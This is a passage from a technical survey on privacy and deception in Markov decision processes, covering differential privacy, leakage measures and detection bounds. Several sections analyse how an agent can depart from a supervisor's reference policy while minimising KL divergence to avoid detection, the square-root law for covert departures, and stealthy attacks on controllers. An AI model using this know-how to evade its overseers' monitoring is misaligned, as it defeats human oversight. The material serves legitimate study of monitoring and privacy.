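| 0.1 | 23.5 | 46% | 1.39 |
| 1 | 2.52 | 20% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 6% | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.03% | 0.001 |

At $\varepsilon=1$, lowering the value of the hill road from 5 to 4 would reduce her chance of choosing it only from 80% to 71%, so her choice reveals little about the exact value but much more about which road she prefers. An observer who considers the values (5, 2) and (2, 5) equally likely, sees a policy of taking the hill road, and guesses that she prefers it will be right 80% of the time. The guarantee is far weaker for this pair because swapping the two values takes six adjacent steps. Noise 4.2 times as large would extend the $\varepsilon=1$ guarantee to the swap, but she would then take the road she values less 42% of the time.

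Repetition makes this worse. If she draws fresh noise and a new policy every week, an observer who takes the majority of ten policies identifies her preferred road 98% of the time. She can avoid this by drawing the noise once and planning from the same noisy rewards every week. Planning from them is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee.

In the paper's experiments, the loss depends strongly on the scale of the rewards. Two agents on a 4 by 4 grid earn a reward for meeting in one corner. With a goal reward of 5, they lose 5% of their total reward on average at $\varepsilon=1.3$ and 108% at $\varepsilon=0.1$. With a goal reward of 50, they lose only 1.5% at $\varepsilon=0.1$. Because $b$ is 2 in both cases, the same $\varepsilon$ protects a change of 40% in the smaller goal reward but only 4% in the larger one. The paper nevertheless presents the larger gap between rewards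 as a source of robustness.

When several agents send their rewards to a central planner, each agent can add noise before sending, or the planner can add it to the joint reward. The first method needs $\sigma=2.52$ however many agents there are, and the agents don't have to trust the planner. For the second method with ten agents, the paper sets $\sigma$ at 66,174, because one agent's entry appears in the joint reward once for every combination of the others' actions, or 262,144 times. A $\sigma$ of 129 would be enough, because each appearance changes by only $b/10$ and the Gaussian mechanism depends on the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is about $51b$. The first method is still much better.

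A third experiment tests the noise against an observer that extrapolates a vehicle's acceleration to guess where it is going. The vehicle chooses among 400 waypoints on its way to a target. Without noise, the observer identifies the target when the vehicle is 101.5 km away. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, the vehicle gets 54 km closer before this happens. The privacy guarantee doesn't cover this result, because moving the target changes more than one entry of the reward function. The observer also doesn't account for deliberate detours.

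### Perturbing probabilities without breaking them

An agent's knowledge of its environment can be sensitive too. Gohari, Hale and Topcu (2020), in *Privacy-Preserving Policy Synthesis in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a corporation that has worked out which startups are likely to succeed and reveals this to competitors by investing. Gaussian noise doesn't suit transition probabilities because it can make them negative and stop them from adding up to 1.

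The *Dirichlet mechanism*, which Gohari, Wu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *The Dirichlet Mechanism for Differential Privacy on the Unit Simplex*, replaces a probability vector $p$ with a random vector $x$ whose density is proportional to

$$\prod_i x_i^{\,kp_i-1}.$$

The result is always a valid probability vector. Its mean is $p$, and entry $i$ has variance $p_i(1-p_i)/(k+1)$. For a bridge that is open three mornings in four, $k=24$ gives a standard deviation of 0.087. Increasing $k$ makes the result more accurate but less private.

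The mechanism needs a positive $\delta$ because the ratio between the densities for two adjacent inputs can grow without limit as an entry of $x$ approaches 0. The bound $\varepsilon$ therefore applies only to outputs whose relevant entries stay above a threshold, and $\delta$ limits the probability of the other outputs.

In one example, 100 experts each give the probabilities of three events, and the mechanism perturbs the average forecast. With $k=24$, it achieves $\varepsilon=1.18$ and $\delta=0.05$. Much of this privacy comes from the averaging, which reduces each expert's influence by a factor of 100. A planner who perturbs transition vectors one at a time doesn't have this benefit. With the same $k$, $\delta$ and lower limits on the probabilities, the formulas give an $\varepsilon$ of about 11 for a single vector, even for changes as small as $b=0.1$.

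The 2020 paper perturbs every transition vector independently, plans with the perturbed model and releases the policy. It also bounds the gap between the policy's value in the perturbed model and its expected value in the true environment. It computes these bounds in polynomial time by evaluating the policy under the most pessimistic and most optimistic transition probabilities that are close to the perturbed ones. For 20 states, five actions and ten steps, this computation took about five seconds for each value of $k$, and the bounds tightened as $k$ grew.

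The guarantee covers the policy but not the trajectories an agent produces by following it, because the environment's transitions still happen with their true probabilities. An observer who watches the bridge for 100 mornings can estimate how often it opens with a standard error of 0.043, however much noise was added during planning. Rewards don't have this problem, because the agent doesn't use them again when it follows the policy.

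### Replacing a path with a nearby one

A user may have to report a sequence of places, such as the zones a taxi passes through. *Towards Differential Privacy for Symbolic Systems* (2018) defines differential privacy for such sequences, which it calls words. *Differential Privacy for Symbolic Systems with Application to Markov Chains* (Chen, Leahy and colleagues, 2022) gives one mechanism that works online, as the user moves, and one that works offline, on a finished word.

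With $m$ possible symbols, the online mechanism reports each true symbol with probability

$$\tau=\frac{1}{(m-1)e^{-\varepsilon/k}+1}$$

and otherwise picks one of the other symbols at random. Each position where two words differ changes the probability of a report by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/k}$. Adjacent words differ in at most $k$ positions, so the total factor is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$.

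For a word of length $n$, the offline mechanism first draws a number of errors $\ell$ with probability proportional to $\binom n\ell(m-1)^\ell e^{-\varepsilon\ell/2k}$. It then picks a random word with exactly $\ell$ errors. Listing all the words would take too long, so an automaton builds the word one symbol at a time and keeps count of the errors.

Suppose a taxi makes 20 reports, each naming one of four zones, and $\varepsilon=2$. If $k=1$, the online mechanism makes 5.8 errors on average and the offline one makes 10.5, even though the offline mechanism has access to the whole word. The offline mechanism makes more errors because its exponent has a 2 in the denominator. The general proof needs this 2 because the normalizing constant can change with the input, but when every word is permitted, the constant is the same for all inputs. The offline mechanism therefore satisfies the privacy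 guarantee with $\varepsilon=1$, and makes more errors than $\varepsilon=2$ requires.

The choice of $k$ matters more. If the taxi waits at a clinic for five reports, hiding the visit means changing five symbols. Setting $k=5$ covers this, but the online mechanism then makes 13.4 errors in 20 reports, close to the 15 it would make by reporting zones completely at random.

Random errors can also produce impossible routes, which an observer with a map would recognize as false. Chen and colleagues therefore adapt both mechanisms to Markov chains, so that they report only moves the chain could make. In the offline version, the automaton rules out impossible moves. In the online version, a false report can make it impossible to report the next true state, and the reported path may then move at random.

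Two papers from 2026 reduce these errors. *Differential Privacy for Symbolic Trajectories via the Permute-and-Flip Mechanism* (Benvenuti, Rao and Hale, 2026) changes how the offline mechanism draws the number of errors. The expected error is provably never higher than before, and on traffic data it falls by up to 55%. *Differential Privacy for Markov Chain State Trajectories* (Benvenuti and Hale, 2026) addresses the wandering. It gives each possible move with probability $p$ a length of $-\ln p$, so the shortest route between two states is also the most likely. The mechanism is more likely to report states with a short route to the true state, which draws the reported path back towards the real one. On credit, traffic and internet data at $\varepsilon=3$, the reported paths have up to 80% less entropy than those of the earlier online mechanism.

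Part of this gain may come from a change in the definition of adjacency. Benvenuti and Hale call two paths adjacent if the distances between their states add up to at most $\rho$, and suggest $\rho=-\ln 0.1\approx2.3$ as an example. If the taxi moves between two neighbouring zones with probability 1/4 in either direction, and no other route is likelier, the distance between the zones is 1.39. Replacing one zone in a path with such a neighbour therefore gives an adjacent path, but making two such replacements does not, and neither does replacing one zone with another three such moves away. The older definition with $k=1$ protects any single replacement, however distant, so $\varepsilon=3$ gives a different guarantee under each definition. Benvenuti and Hale report that a similar mechanism is inaccurate under the older definition.

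### Protecting the people whose data train a policy

In reinforcement learning, the agent doesn't know the MDP and learns from experience, which may come from people. In a medical application, each episode could be one patient's treatment. The usual measure of performance is *regret*, the total reward lost during learning compared with always following the best policy.

A patient's treatment should depend on her own symptoms, so *joint* differential privacy limits only how much her data affect other patients' recommendations. If one user's data change, the distribution of everything the algorithm recommends to all the other users may change by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. *Private Reinforcement Learning with PAC and Regret Guarantees* (Vietri et al., 2020) gave early guarantees of this kind. Under *local* differential privacy, the subject of *Local Differential Privacy for Regret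 Minimization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), each user randomizes their own record before sending it, so that any two records would produce similar messages. This removes the need for a trusted server. *Vanilla Policy Optimization Is Both Optimal and Differentially Private* (2026) uses a third version, which covers the complete record of released policies. A policy is a rule for all states, so the algorithm can release it without revealing which state a particular patient was in.

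For joint privacy, Qiao and Wang (2022), in *Near-Optimal Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm whose regret after $T$ steps is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\sqrt{SAH^2T}+\frac{S^2AH^3}{\varepsilon},$$

with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps. The first term is the unavoidable cost of learning without privacy. The second is the cost of privacy, and it doesn't grow in proportion to any power of $T$. The private algorithm therefore matches the non-private lower bound once $T$ exceeds $S^3AH^4/\varepsilon^2$. For 20 states, five actions, ten steps and $\varepsilon=1$, that is 400 million steps, or 40 million patients. The result that privacy is eventually free is correct, but few hospitals would get that far.

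Local privacy increases regret more because every user adds noise. The noise from $K$ users adds up to about $\sqrt K/\varepsilon$, while the ordinary sampling error is about $\sqrt K$. Both grow at the same rate in $K$, so more data doesn't make the noise negligible, and privacy multiplies the main term of the regret instead of adding a separate one.

### Which attacks each guarantee covers

An attacker with a released policy may want to know what it is for, where it was trained or whose data went into it.

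| What the attacker wants | Protection that limits the attack | Protection that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function | noise in the rewards before planning | joint or local privacy for users |
| The training environment | Dirichlet noise in the transition model, for small changes | joint or local privacy for users |
| Whether a user's data were in the training set | joint or local privacy for users | noise in the rewards |

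Inverse reinforcement learning, described in the first section, recovers rewards from a policy. Joint privacy doesn't prevent this, since the reward function is the same in every episode and doesn't change when one user is removed. A policy that performs well under joint privacy is close to optimal for the true reward, so an attacker can infer the reward from it. Adding noise to the rewards limits the attack. In the three-state example, an attacker who guesses the preferred road from the policy is always right without noise, but only 80% of the time at $\varepsilon=1$ and 54% at $\varepsilon=0.1$.

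*How You Act Tells a Lot* (2019) attacks the privacy of policies trained by deep reinforcement learning. If the attacker wants to learn the environment, such as the floor plan of a building, privacy for users again fails to protect it, because every episode takes place in the same building. The Dirichlet mechanism doesn't hide the floor plan either. It requires every probability in the vector to be positive, but walls give some moves probability zero. A planner could apply it to only the possible moves, but the perturbed model would still contain every wall.

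A *membership inference attack* tries to determine whether particular data were in the training set. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) carries out such an attack without access to the model's internals, and finds it more effective against collections of trajectories than against individual ones. Differential privacy also protects groups less than individuals. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0$, an attack that wrongly identifies 1% of non-members as members can detect at most 2.7% of individual members. For a group of five users who were either all in the training set or all absent, the effective $\varepsilon$ is 5, which is too large to usefully limit the detection rate.

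### Small influence and lasting uncertainty

Chen and colleagues distinguish differential privacy from opacity on the grounds that their users choose to share data, whereas opacity protects a secret from an observer. Shi and colleagues add that differential privacy perturbs an output, while opacity shapes behaviour. The private reward function doesn't fit either distinction, because its noise changes the agent's behaviour under observation. The more important difference is in what the two definitions guarantee.

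Differential privacy limits how much one input can influence what the observer sees, but it doesn't guarantee that the observer will be uncertain afterwards. Suppose two reward functions are adjacent, and an observer is already 95% sure which one the courier has. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0$, any output leaves the observer between 87% and 98% sure. The mechanism satisfies differential privacy even though the observer has nearly learned her secret. Judged by Shi and colleagues' conditional entropy, this would be a failure.

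Opacity guarantees that the observer will never be certain, but outside knowledge can remove that uncertainty. In the courier's logs, one scan after the gate means she is either with the customer or at the clinic. If the customer phones to say nobody has come, the observer knows she is at the clinic. The call alone would not prove this, because she could still be on the road. If the logs were differentially private with $\delta=0$, seeing them could change the observer's odds between two adjacent rounds by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, whether or not the customer had phoned.

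## How the measures disagree and which question each one answers

Differential privacy and conditional entropy can lead to opposite conclusions about the same output because they answer different questions. The same is true of most of the other measures.

| What is hidden | What the observer knows | Measure | What a good value promises | How hard it is to optimize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A departure from instructions | The reference policy and, for the best test, the agent's policy | KL divergence | Any test on a few paths makes many errors | Convex for the agent if the supervisor sees every state, otherwise NP-hard; NP-hard for the supervisor |
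| A route | The policy | Path entropy | Identifying the route takes many yes-or-no questions | Convex, sometimes with a time limit |
| A secret, odds ignored | The automaton | Opacity | The observer is never certain | PSPACE-complete to check |
| A secret in a random system | The dynamics and the policy | Conditional entropy | The observer stays uncertain on average | Known methods find local optima |
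| A program's input | The program and the prior | Min-entropy leakage | The chance of a correct guess grows by a limited factor | Simple formula for the capacity |
| Household consumption | The controller's policy and the demand statistics | Leakage rate | Readings add little information on average | Dynamic program over beliefs |
| One entry of a reward function, or one user's data | Possibly everything else | Differential privacy | The output barely changes the odds between adjacent inputs | Easy to achieve with noise, at a cost in performance |

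### Two programs that change places

*On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) compares two programs that receive a uniformly random secret of $8k$ bits. The "all-or-nothing" program prints the whole secret if its last three bits are 0 and otherwise prints 1. The "last-bits" program always prints the last $k+1$ bits.

Both programs are deterministic, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the output. For the all-or-nothing program this is

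$$\tfrac78\log_2\tfrac87+\tfrac18\times 8k\approx k+0.169\text{ bits},$$

compared with $k+1$ bits for the last-bits program. Mutual information therefore rates the all-or-nothing program as slightly safer, although it lets an observer guess the secret at least one time in eight. After the last-bits program, a guess is right with probability $1/2^{7k-1}$. The table gives the values for $k=8$, a 64-bit secret.

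| Measure | All-or-nothing | Last-bits | Safer program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 8.17 bits | 9 bits | All-or-nothing |
| Average number of guesses needed | 7 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁶ | All-or-nothing |
| Chance that the first guess is right | 12.5% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | Last-bits |
| Min-entropy leakage | 61 bits | 9 bits | Last-bits |

The average number of guesses is misleading because the seven runs in eight that reveal almost nothing dominate it. Fano's inequality doesn't separate the programs either. It gives a minimum error probability of 86% for the all-or-nothing program and 84% for the last-bits program, while the true values are 87.5% and almost 100%. Mestel traces the problem to the fact that mutual information was designed for channels that are used many times, where an average number of bits is the right quantity, while an observer of a program may get only one output.

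Min-entropy leakage also misses some differences between programs. Smith's third program prints all but the last three bits of the secret and leaks 61 bits, the same as the all-or-nothing program. But an observer allowed three guesses finds the secret 37.5% of the time after the third program and 12.5% of the time after the all-or-nothing program. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the all-or-nothing program may be more dangerous, because the observer can tell when it has revealed the secret and guess only then, without ever setting off the alarm.

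Mutual information sometimes gives the better warning. Smith points out that testing whether a secret equals a given value and testing whether it is at most that value each have a min-entropy leakage of 1 bit. For a random four-digit PIN, the mutual information is 0.0015 bits for the equality test and 1 bit for a comparison that splits the PINs in half. Fourteen well-chosen comparisons identify any PIN, but a guess after 14 equality tests is right only 0.15% of the time.

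### What the observer learned and what remains unknown

In Shi and colleagues' example, two runs produce the same record, so the record leaks nothing about the secret, and the mutual information and the min-entropy leakage are both 0. The conditional entropy is only 0.081 bits because an observer who knows the policy was already 99% sure of the secret before seeing the record. Conditional entropy measures the uncertainty that remains, whether or not the record reduced it.

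Which measure matters depends on what the designer controls. The designer of a PIN checker doesn't choose customers' PINs and can limit only what the checker adds to a thief's knowledge. In Shi and colleagues' problem, the agent affects how likely the secret is. It could therefore achieve zero leakage by always ending in a secret state, even though this would hide nothing.

Measures of change also differ in whether they use a ratio or a difference. Min-entropy leakage uses a ratio, which *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) considers more suitable because secrets such as passwords are hard to guess. But an increase in the chance of a correct guess from 0.01% to 0.02% counts as 1 bit, and so does an increase from 50% to 100%. A designer who wants to estimate harm also needs the chance of a correct guess after the observation.

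### Average outputs and the worst output

Averages can hide a rare output that reveals everything. *Maximal leakage* is the capacity formula from the discussion of programs, applied to the secrets that can occur. *Pointwise maximal leakage* applies the same idea to a single output $y$:

$$\log_2\max_x\frac{C(x,y)}{\Pr(y)}.$$

It is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing $y$ can multiply any attacker's expected gain. The table compares three programs that handle a random four-digit PIN.

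| | Tests one PIN | Prints the PIN in one run out of 1,000 | Always prints the PIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.0015 bits | 0.013 bits | 13.3 bits |
| Maximal leakage | 1 bit | 3.5 bits | 13.3 bits |
| Leakage of the worst output | 13.3 bits | 13.3 bits | 13.3 bits |
| Chance that the PIN is fully revealed | 0.01% | 0.1% | 100% |

Mutual information averages the number of bits, so a rare disclosure barely affects it. Maximal leakage averages the factors before taking the logarithm, which gives large disclosures more weight. Requiring small maximal leakage is therefore stricter than requiring small mutual information, as *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* proves. Maximal leakage is still an average over outputs, which *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022) suggests may be insufficient in areas such as healthcare. *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond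 Local Differential Privacy* (2026) likewise warns that rare, revealing outputs can cause risk to be severely underestimated.

Measuring only the worst output is not enough either, because all three programs then have the same value. Smith makes this objection to an earlier worst-case measure, the smallest expected number of guesses after any output. By that measure, a password checker is as bad as a program that prints the password. A designer needs to know both how much an output can reveal and how often that output occurs.

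*Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) notes that a limit on mutual information can permit rare, large disclosures, while differential privacy limits the privacy loss in every case, up to $\delta$. That allowance can also permit rare, large disclosures. A program that prints the PIN in one run out of 1,000 fails the test for opacity but satisfies differential privacy with $\varepsilon=0$ and $\delta=0.001$, and only a smaller $\delta$ rules it out.

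### A supervisor who knows what the agent wants

Karabag and colleagues compared KL divergence with two ways of keeping the agent's occupation measure close to the reference one. The *L1 norm* sums the absolute differences between the entries, and the *L2 norm* is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

One test used a random MDP with 21 states, in which an obedient agent reached the deceptive agent's target with probability 0.30. The other used a road map of part of San Francisco, with intersections as states and roads as actions. Its reference policy imitated average drivers, based on Google Maps traffic data, and reached the intersection with the most crime with probability 0.28. The deceptive agent's goal was to patrol that intersection without being noticed. In both tests, the deceptive agent had to reach its target with probability 0.9.

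For each measure, Karabag and colleagues computed the best policy and ran 100 simulations of 100 paths each. They also simulated the reference policy's rare successes by sampling its paths so that about 90% of them reached the target.

The norm-based policies produced paths that were more probable under the reference policy than those of the KL policy. But the probabilities of the KL policy's paths were closer to those of the rare successes, and its log-likelihood ratio was lower. The two results fit together because

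$$-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^A}\big[\ln\Pr(\text{path}\mid\pi^S)\big]=H\big(\Gamma^{\pi^A}\big)+KL\big(\Gamma^{\pi^A}\|\Gamma^{\pi^S}\big),$$

with entropy in nats. An agent can make its paths more probable under the reference policy by lowering its entropy, which means repeating a few common paths. The norm-based policies cannot have a lower KL divergence than the KL policy, so their advantage must come from lower entropy.

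Suppose the company tells the courier to take the bridge 70% of the time, the main hill road 15% of the time and each of fifteen hill tracks 1% of the time. She needs to take a hill route on 90% of her mornings. She can triple her use of every hill route or put all the extra trips on the main hill road.

| | Main road | Fifteen tracks together | Bridge | L1 distance | KL divergence (nats) | Caught by the rare-route test | Caught by the best test |
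|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | | | | |
| Triple every hill route | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.79 | 45% | 45% |
| Add trips on the main road | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.01 | 15% | 75% |

A company that doesn't know the courier's goal might accuse her if it sees her on a route that is improbable under its instructions, which here means one of the tracks. With this rare-route test, the company accuses an obedient courier 15% of the time, and a courier who adds trips on the main road no more often. A company that knows her plan can use a likelihood-ratio test instead. With the same 15% rate of false accusations, it catches her 75% of the time if she adds trips on the main road and 45% of the time if she triples every route.

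The L1 norm doesn't distinguish between the plans, because it depends on how much probability moves and not on whether the increase is proportional to the instructions. Under the L2 norm, she would spread the extra trips evenly over the sixteen hill routes and so use the tracks more. The pattern in the published tests is therefore not a general property of these norms.

The KL policy would not have hidden the agent in those tests either. By the coin-flip bound, its divergence is at least 0.79 nats per path in the random MDP and 0.85 on the map, or 79 and 85 nats over 100 paths. A supervisor who knew the target could count visits to it and would find about 90, compared with about 30 for an obedient agent. The tests show which policies leave more evidence, but 100 paths are enough to expose all of them.

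### Total variation and the two directions of KL

The courier's two plans have the same total variation from the instructions, 0.6, so the error rates of the best test on one morning add up to 0.4 in both cases. After three mornings, the lowest possible sum is 0.24 if she triples every route and 0.18 if she adds trips on the main road. Total variation gives the exact sum for one observation, but it doesn't determine how quickly that sum falls with more observations. KL divergence adds up over independent paths and only bounds the error rates.

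A bound that works well for small divergences is *Pinsker's inequality*:

$$TV\le\sqrt{KL/2}.$$

When the company tells her always to head for the bridge, which is open three mornings in four, and she takes the hill road on half the mornings, the divergence is 0.144 nats. Pinsker's inequality guarantees that the error rates add up to at least 0.73, close to the true value of 0.75. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality guarantees only 0.43. Once the divergence reaches 2 nats, Pinsker's inequality guarantees nothing, so the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality is the better choice.

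Total variation is symmetric, so both bounds hold with the two distributions in either order, and the order with the smaller divergence gives the tighter bound. For the courier, the divergence is smaller with the reference distribution first, at 0.131 nats. *Gaussian Signalling for Covert Communications* (2018) proves that the same order gives the smaller divergence for a sender who hides a Gaussian signal in noise, where the reference is the noise alone.

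When the supervisor sees many independent paths, the two directions describe different errors. The *Chernoff–Stein lemma* gives the rates for the best tests on $n$ paths:

- If the supervisor fixes the share of deceptive agents it must catch, the rate of false accusations falls roughly as $\exp(-n\,KL(\Gamma^{\pi^A}\|\Gamma^{\pi^S}))$.
- If the supervisor fixes the rate of false accusations, the rate of missed departures falls roughly as $\exp(-n\,KL(\Gamma^{\pi^S}\|\Gamma^{\pi^A}))$.

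Karabag and colleagues minimize the divergence with the agent's distribution first, although one sentence in their 2019 version names the other direction. An agent whose supervisor has a fixed tolerance for false accusations might prefer to minimize the divergence with the reference first. The two can differ greatly. In the earlier example of the agent who must enter a building, plan A has a divergence of 0.638 nats with the agent's distribution first. With the reference first, the divergence is infinite, because an obedient agent stays outside 35% of the time and the deceptive agent never does.

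The infinite value means that staying outside even once proves an agent isn't following the deceptive plan. An obedient agent has a 99% chance of staying outside at least once in 11 paths. A supervisor who accuses every agent that entered on all 11 will therefore catch every deceptive agent and falsely accuse fewer than 1% of obedient ones.

The direction of KL divergence doesn't matter if the agent can raise the probabilities of all successful paths by one factor and lower those of all other paths by another, as the courier does when she triples the probability of every hill route. By the data-processing inequality, that policy minimizes total variation as well as KL divergence in both directions.

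### Choosing a measure

The survey *Technical Privacy Metrics* (2015) gives nine questions for choosing a privacy measure. Four decisions are enough to narrow down the measures discussed here.

1. **Name the secret.** To hide disobedience, compare the distributions of what an obedient and a disobedient agent would show the observer. To hide a fact, measure what the observer can infer about that fact, since a high path entropy may leave it exposed.

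2. **State what the observer knows beforehand.** Conditional entropy and mutual information need reliable probabilities for the secret. Without them, use maximal leakage or differential privacy. If the observer might know what the agent wants, making its paths look probable under the reference policy is not enough.

3. **Count the observations.** For one record, total variation or the chance of a correct guess gives a direct answer. For many independent paths, KL divergence shows how the evidence accumulates. If the observer can choose its questions, as a thief testing PINs can, analyse the whole sequence of questions, because the leakage of one question may not indicate what several will reveal.

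4. **Estimate the harm from one correct guess.** If one guess can empty a bank account, limit the chance of a correct guess and the probability of a fully revealing output. If harm builds up gradually, as when a company profiles many households for advertising, an average such as the leakage rate may be adequate.

The courier's secret is whether she visited the clinic. The observer may know her habits, the logs grow every day, and a single correct inference is enough to do harm. She should therefore limit the probability that the accumulated logs ever let the observer become more than, say, 90% confident that she visited. Opacity does not limit this probability, and a high average conditional entropy limits it only loosely.

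## The assumptions behind the guarantees and what happens when they fail

The courier's logs grow every day, but many of the guarantees described so far cover only a single record or a fixed number of records. Most also assume that the model of the environment is exact, that the observer neither learns nor interferes, and that the record contains everything the observer sees.

### More observations

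KL divergence adds up over independent paths. In the four-state example, it is 0.0444 nats for one path and 4.44 for 100. The best test counts how often the agent reaches its target, so the error rates are easy to compute.

| Paths | Bretagnolle–Huber bound on the sum of error rates | Sum for the best test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.15 |

After 100 paths, the best test flags an agent as deceptive if it has reached the target at least 15 times. This test wrongly flags 7% of obedient agents and misses 8% of deceptive ones, so its error rates sum to about 0.15. The bound of 0.006 means only that no test can have a smaller sum, not that any test comes close to it. A bound this small therefore no longer guarantees the agent protection, but it doesn't prove that the supervisor will catch the agent.

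By the Chernoff–Stein lemma, a test that catches a fixed share of deceptive agents can have a false accusation rate that falls roughly as $\exp(-0.0444\,n)$ over $n$ paths. An agent that keeps departing at a constant rate therefore cannot stay hidden forever. But the lemma describes the long run, and the exponential alone can be inaccurate at 100 paths. It gives a false accusation rate of 1.2%, while a test that accuses at 20 visits catches 54% of deceptive agents and wrongly accuses only 0.2% of obedient ones. If both error rates must fall, the best exponent is the smaller *Chernoff information*, which is 0.0101 per path here.

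*Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs* (Santi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the lemma to a system that never stops and so produces one long run instead of many independent paths. In the paper, a controller sends actions to an actuator that may execute different ones, and the controller sees only the resulting states. The extension requires a finite divergence and a system that keeps returning to the same states under every policy. Over an infinite run, the controller is certain to detect any stationary actuator policy that changes the probabilities of moving between states.

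A policy that leaves the transition probabilities between states unchanged can't be detected from the states, however long the run lasts. In an example from Santi and colleagues, two actions lead to the same next states with the same probabilities but earn rewards of 5 and 4. An actuator that swaps the first action for the second reduces the controller's reward in that state by a fifth, and the states don't reveal the swap. Santi and colleagues suggest that a controller consider a slightly less rewarding policy if the hard-to-detect departures from it would do less damage.

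### The square-root law

An agent can survive long observation by departing less often as the observations accumulate. Suppose it departs on a small share $\alpha$ of $n$ observations. Let $Q_1$ be the distribution of what the observer sees when it departs and $Q_2$ the reference distribution. The divergence per observation is then about $\alpha^2\chi^2/2$, where

$$\chi^2=\sum_x\frac{(Q_1(x)-Q_2(x))^2}{Q_2(x)}.$$

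Because this grows with the square of $\alpha$, rare departures add very little. To keep the total divergence below $\eta$, the agent can depart about

$$n\alpha=\sqrt{\frac{2\eta n}{\chi^2}}$$

times. This is the *square-root law* of covert communication, in which a sender hides the fact that it is sending anything.

Under $Q_1$ the courier always goes to the hill, and under $Q_2$ she goes to the bridge on three mornings in four, so $\chi^2$ is 3. If she limits the total divergence to 0.1 nats, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that the error rates of any test add up to at least 0.78. She can then go to the hill on purpose about 2.6 times in 100 mornings, but only about 26 times in 10,000.

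Chang and Bloch (2023), in *Covert Online Decision Making*, apply the law to an agent that probes a system to learn which of several hypotheses is true, while an adversary looks for signs of probing. The chance of a wrong conclusion can fall exponentially in $n$ when the agent doesn't need to hide, but only exponentially in $\sqrt n$ when the total divergence is limited. The best exponent depends on how much the agent learns from a probe, divided by the square root of the probe's $\chi^2$ for the adversary. An agent that would otherwise use two probes equally often therefore uses the less visible one more. Chang and Bloch prove that no policy that chooses each probe based on its current best guess can do better.

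The guarantees assume that no mixture of probes looks to the adversary exactly like doing nothing. If one did, the agent could probe all the time. The courier had such a mixture when the company watched only the bridge and she replaced her ferry trips with hill trips.

### Stealthy attacks on linear control systems

Engineers have found similar limits for systems with continuous states, such as vehicles and industrial plants. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) considers a linear system with Gaussian noise, in which an attacker replaces the control inputs. The controller predicts each measurement with a *Kalman filter*, which combines a model of the system with past measurements.

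An attack is $\varepsilon$-stealthy if no detector can catch it with at least a fixed probability while its false-alarm rate falls faster than $e^{-\varepsilon k}$ after $k$ measurements. This requires the divergence between attacked and normal measurements to grow by no more than $\varepsilon$ per step in the long run. For a system with one output, Bai and colleagues prove that the attack can add at most $d-1$ to the filter's mean squared error, where $d$ is the larger solution of

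$$d=2\varepsilon+1+\ln d .$$

For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the limit is 0.21 times the normal variance of the gap between predicted and actual measurements. It rises to 0.77 times that variance for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 3.5 times for $\varepsilon=1$.

For small $\varepsilon$ it is about $2\sqrt\varepsilon$. An attacker with a total divergence budget of $\eta$ can therefore add about $2\sqrt{\eta n}$ over $n$ steps, which is the square-root law again. *Fundamental Stealthiness-Distortion Tradeoffs in Dynamical Systems under Injection Attacks* (2020) studies a similar trade-off using the power spectra of the signals.

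An attack can reach the limit if suitable inputs can produce any sequence of outputs. To reach it, the attacker needs to know the intended control inputs and the system's parameters, but gains nothing from seeing the state.

At $\varepsilon=0$ the attacker can do no damage, unlike the actuator that swaps two actions. The results differ because the papers define damage differently. Bai and colleagues measure errors in predicting the output, which the controller monitors, and they exclude systems where some inputs never affect the output. The actuator in Santi and colleagues' example lowers a reward that depends on the action, which the controller cannot see. Whether a hidden attack can do damage therefore depends on whether the controller monitors the quantity used to measure damage.

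### Errors in the model

The courier's divergence of 0.144 nats relies on a bridge that is closed one morning in four. The same is true of most of the other results: the optimal policies for deception, patrols and batteries all come from known probabilities. (The battery controller that works in blocks is an exception, because its leakage bound holds for any demand pattern. So is noise added to a reward function, which has the same privacy guarantee in any environment.)

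The table shows what happens if the courier takes the hill road on half of her mornings but has misjudged the bridge.

| True chance that the bridge is closed | Divergence per morning (nats) | Lowest sum of error rates on one morning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.144 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 0.511 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.51 |
| 0.001 | 2.76 | 0.501 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.50 |

Between the last two rows, the probability changes by 0.001 and the divergence becomes infinite. The last column shows that this hardly matters on a single morning. But if the bridge never closes, one sighting on the hill proves that she disobeyed. She can protect herself by making only transitions she is sure the reference policy can produce, although this may make her own task impossible.

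Model errors can also harm an honest courier. Suppose the company believes that the bridge is closed one morning in four, and tests this against the hypothesis that the courier uses the hill road on half of all mornings. If the bridge is really closed two mornings in five, the log-likelihood ratio of an obedient courier rises by an average of 0.034 nats per morning, so the company will eventually accuse her, however high it sets its threshold.

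*Robust* MDPs address model error in general. *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP* (2022) includes a version that plans for the worst transition probabilities within a KL divergence $\rho$ of a nominal model:

$$KL\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,P^{o}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\le\rho .$$

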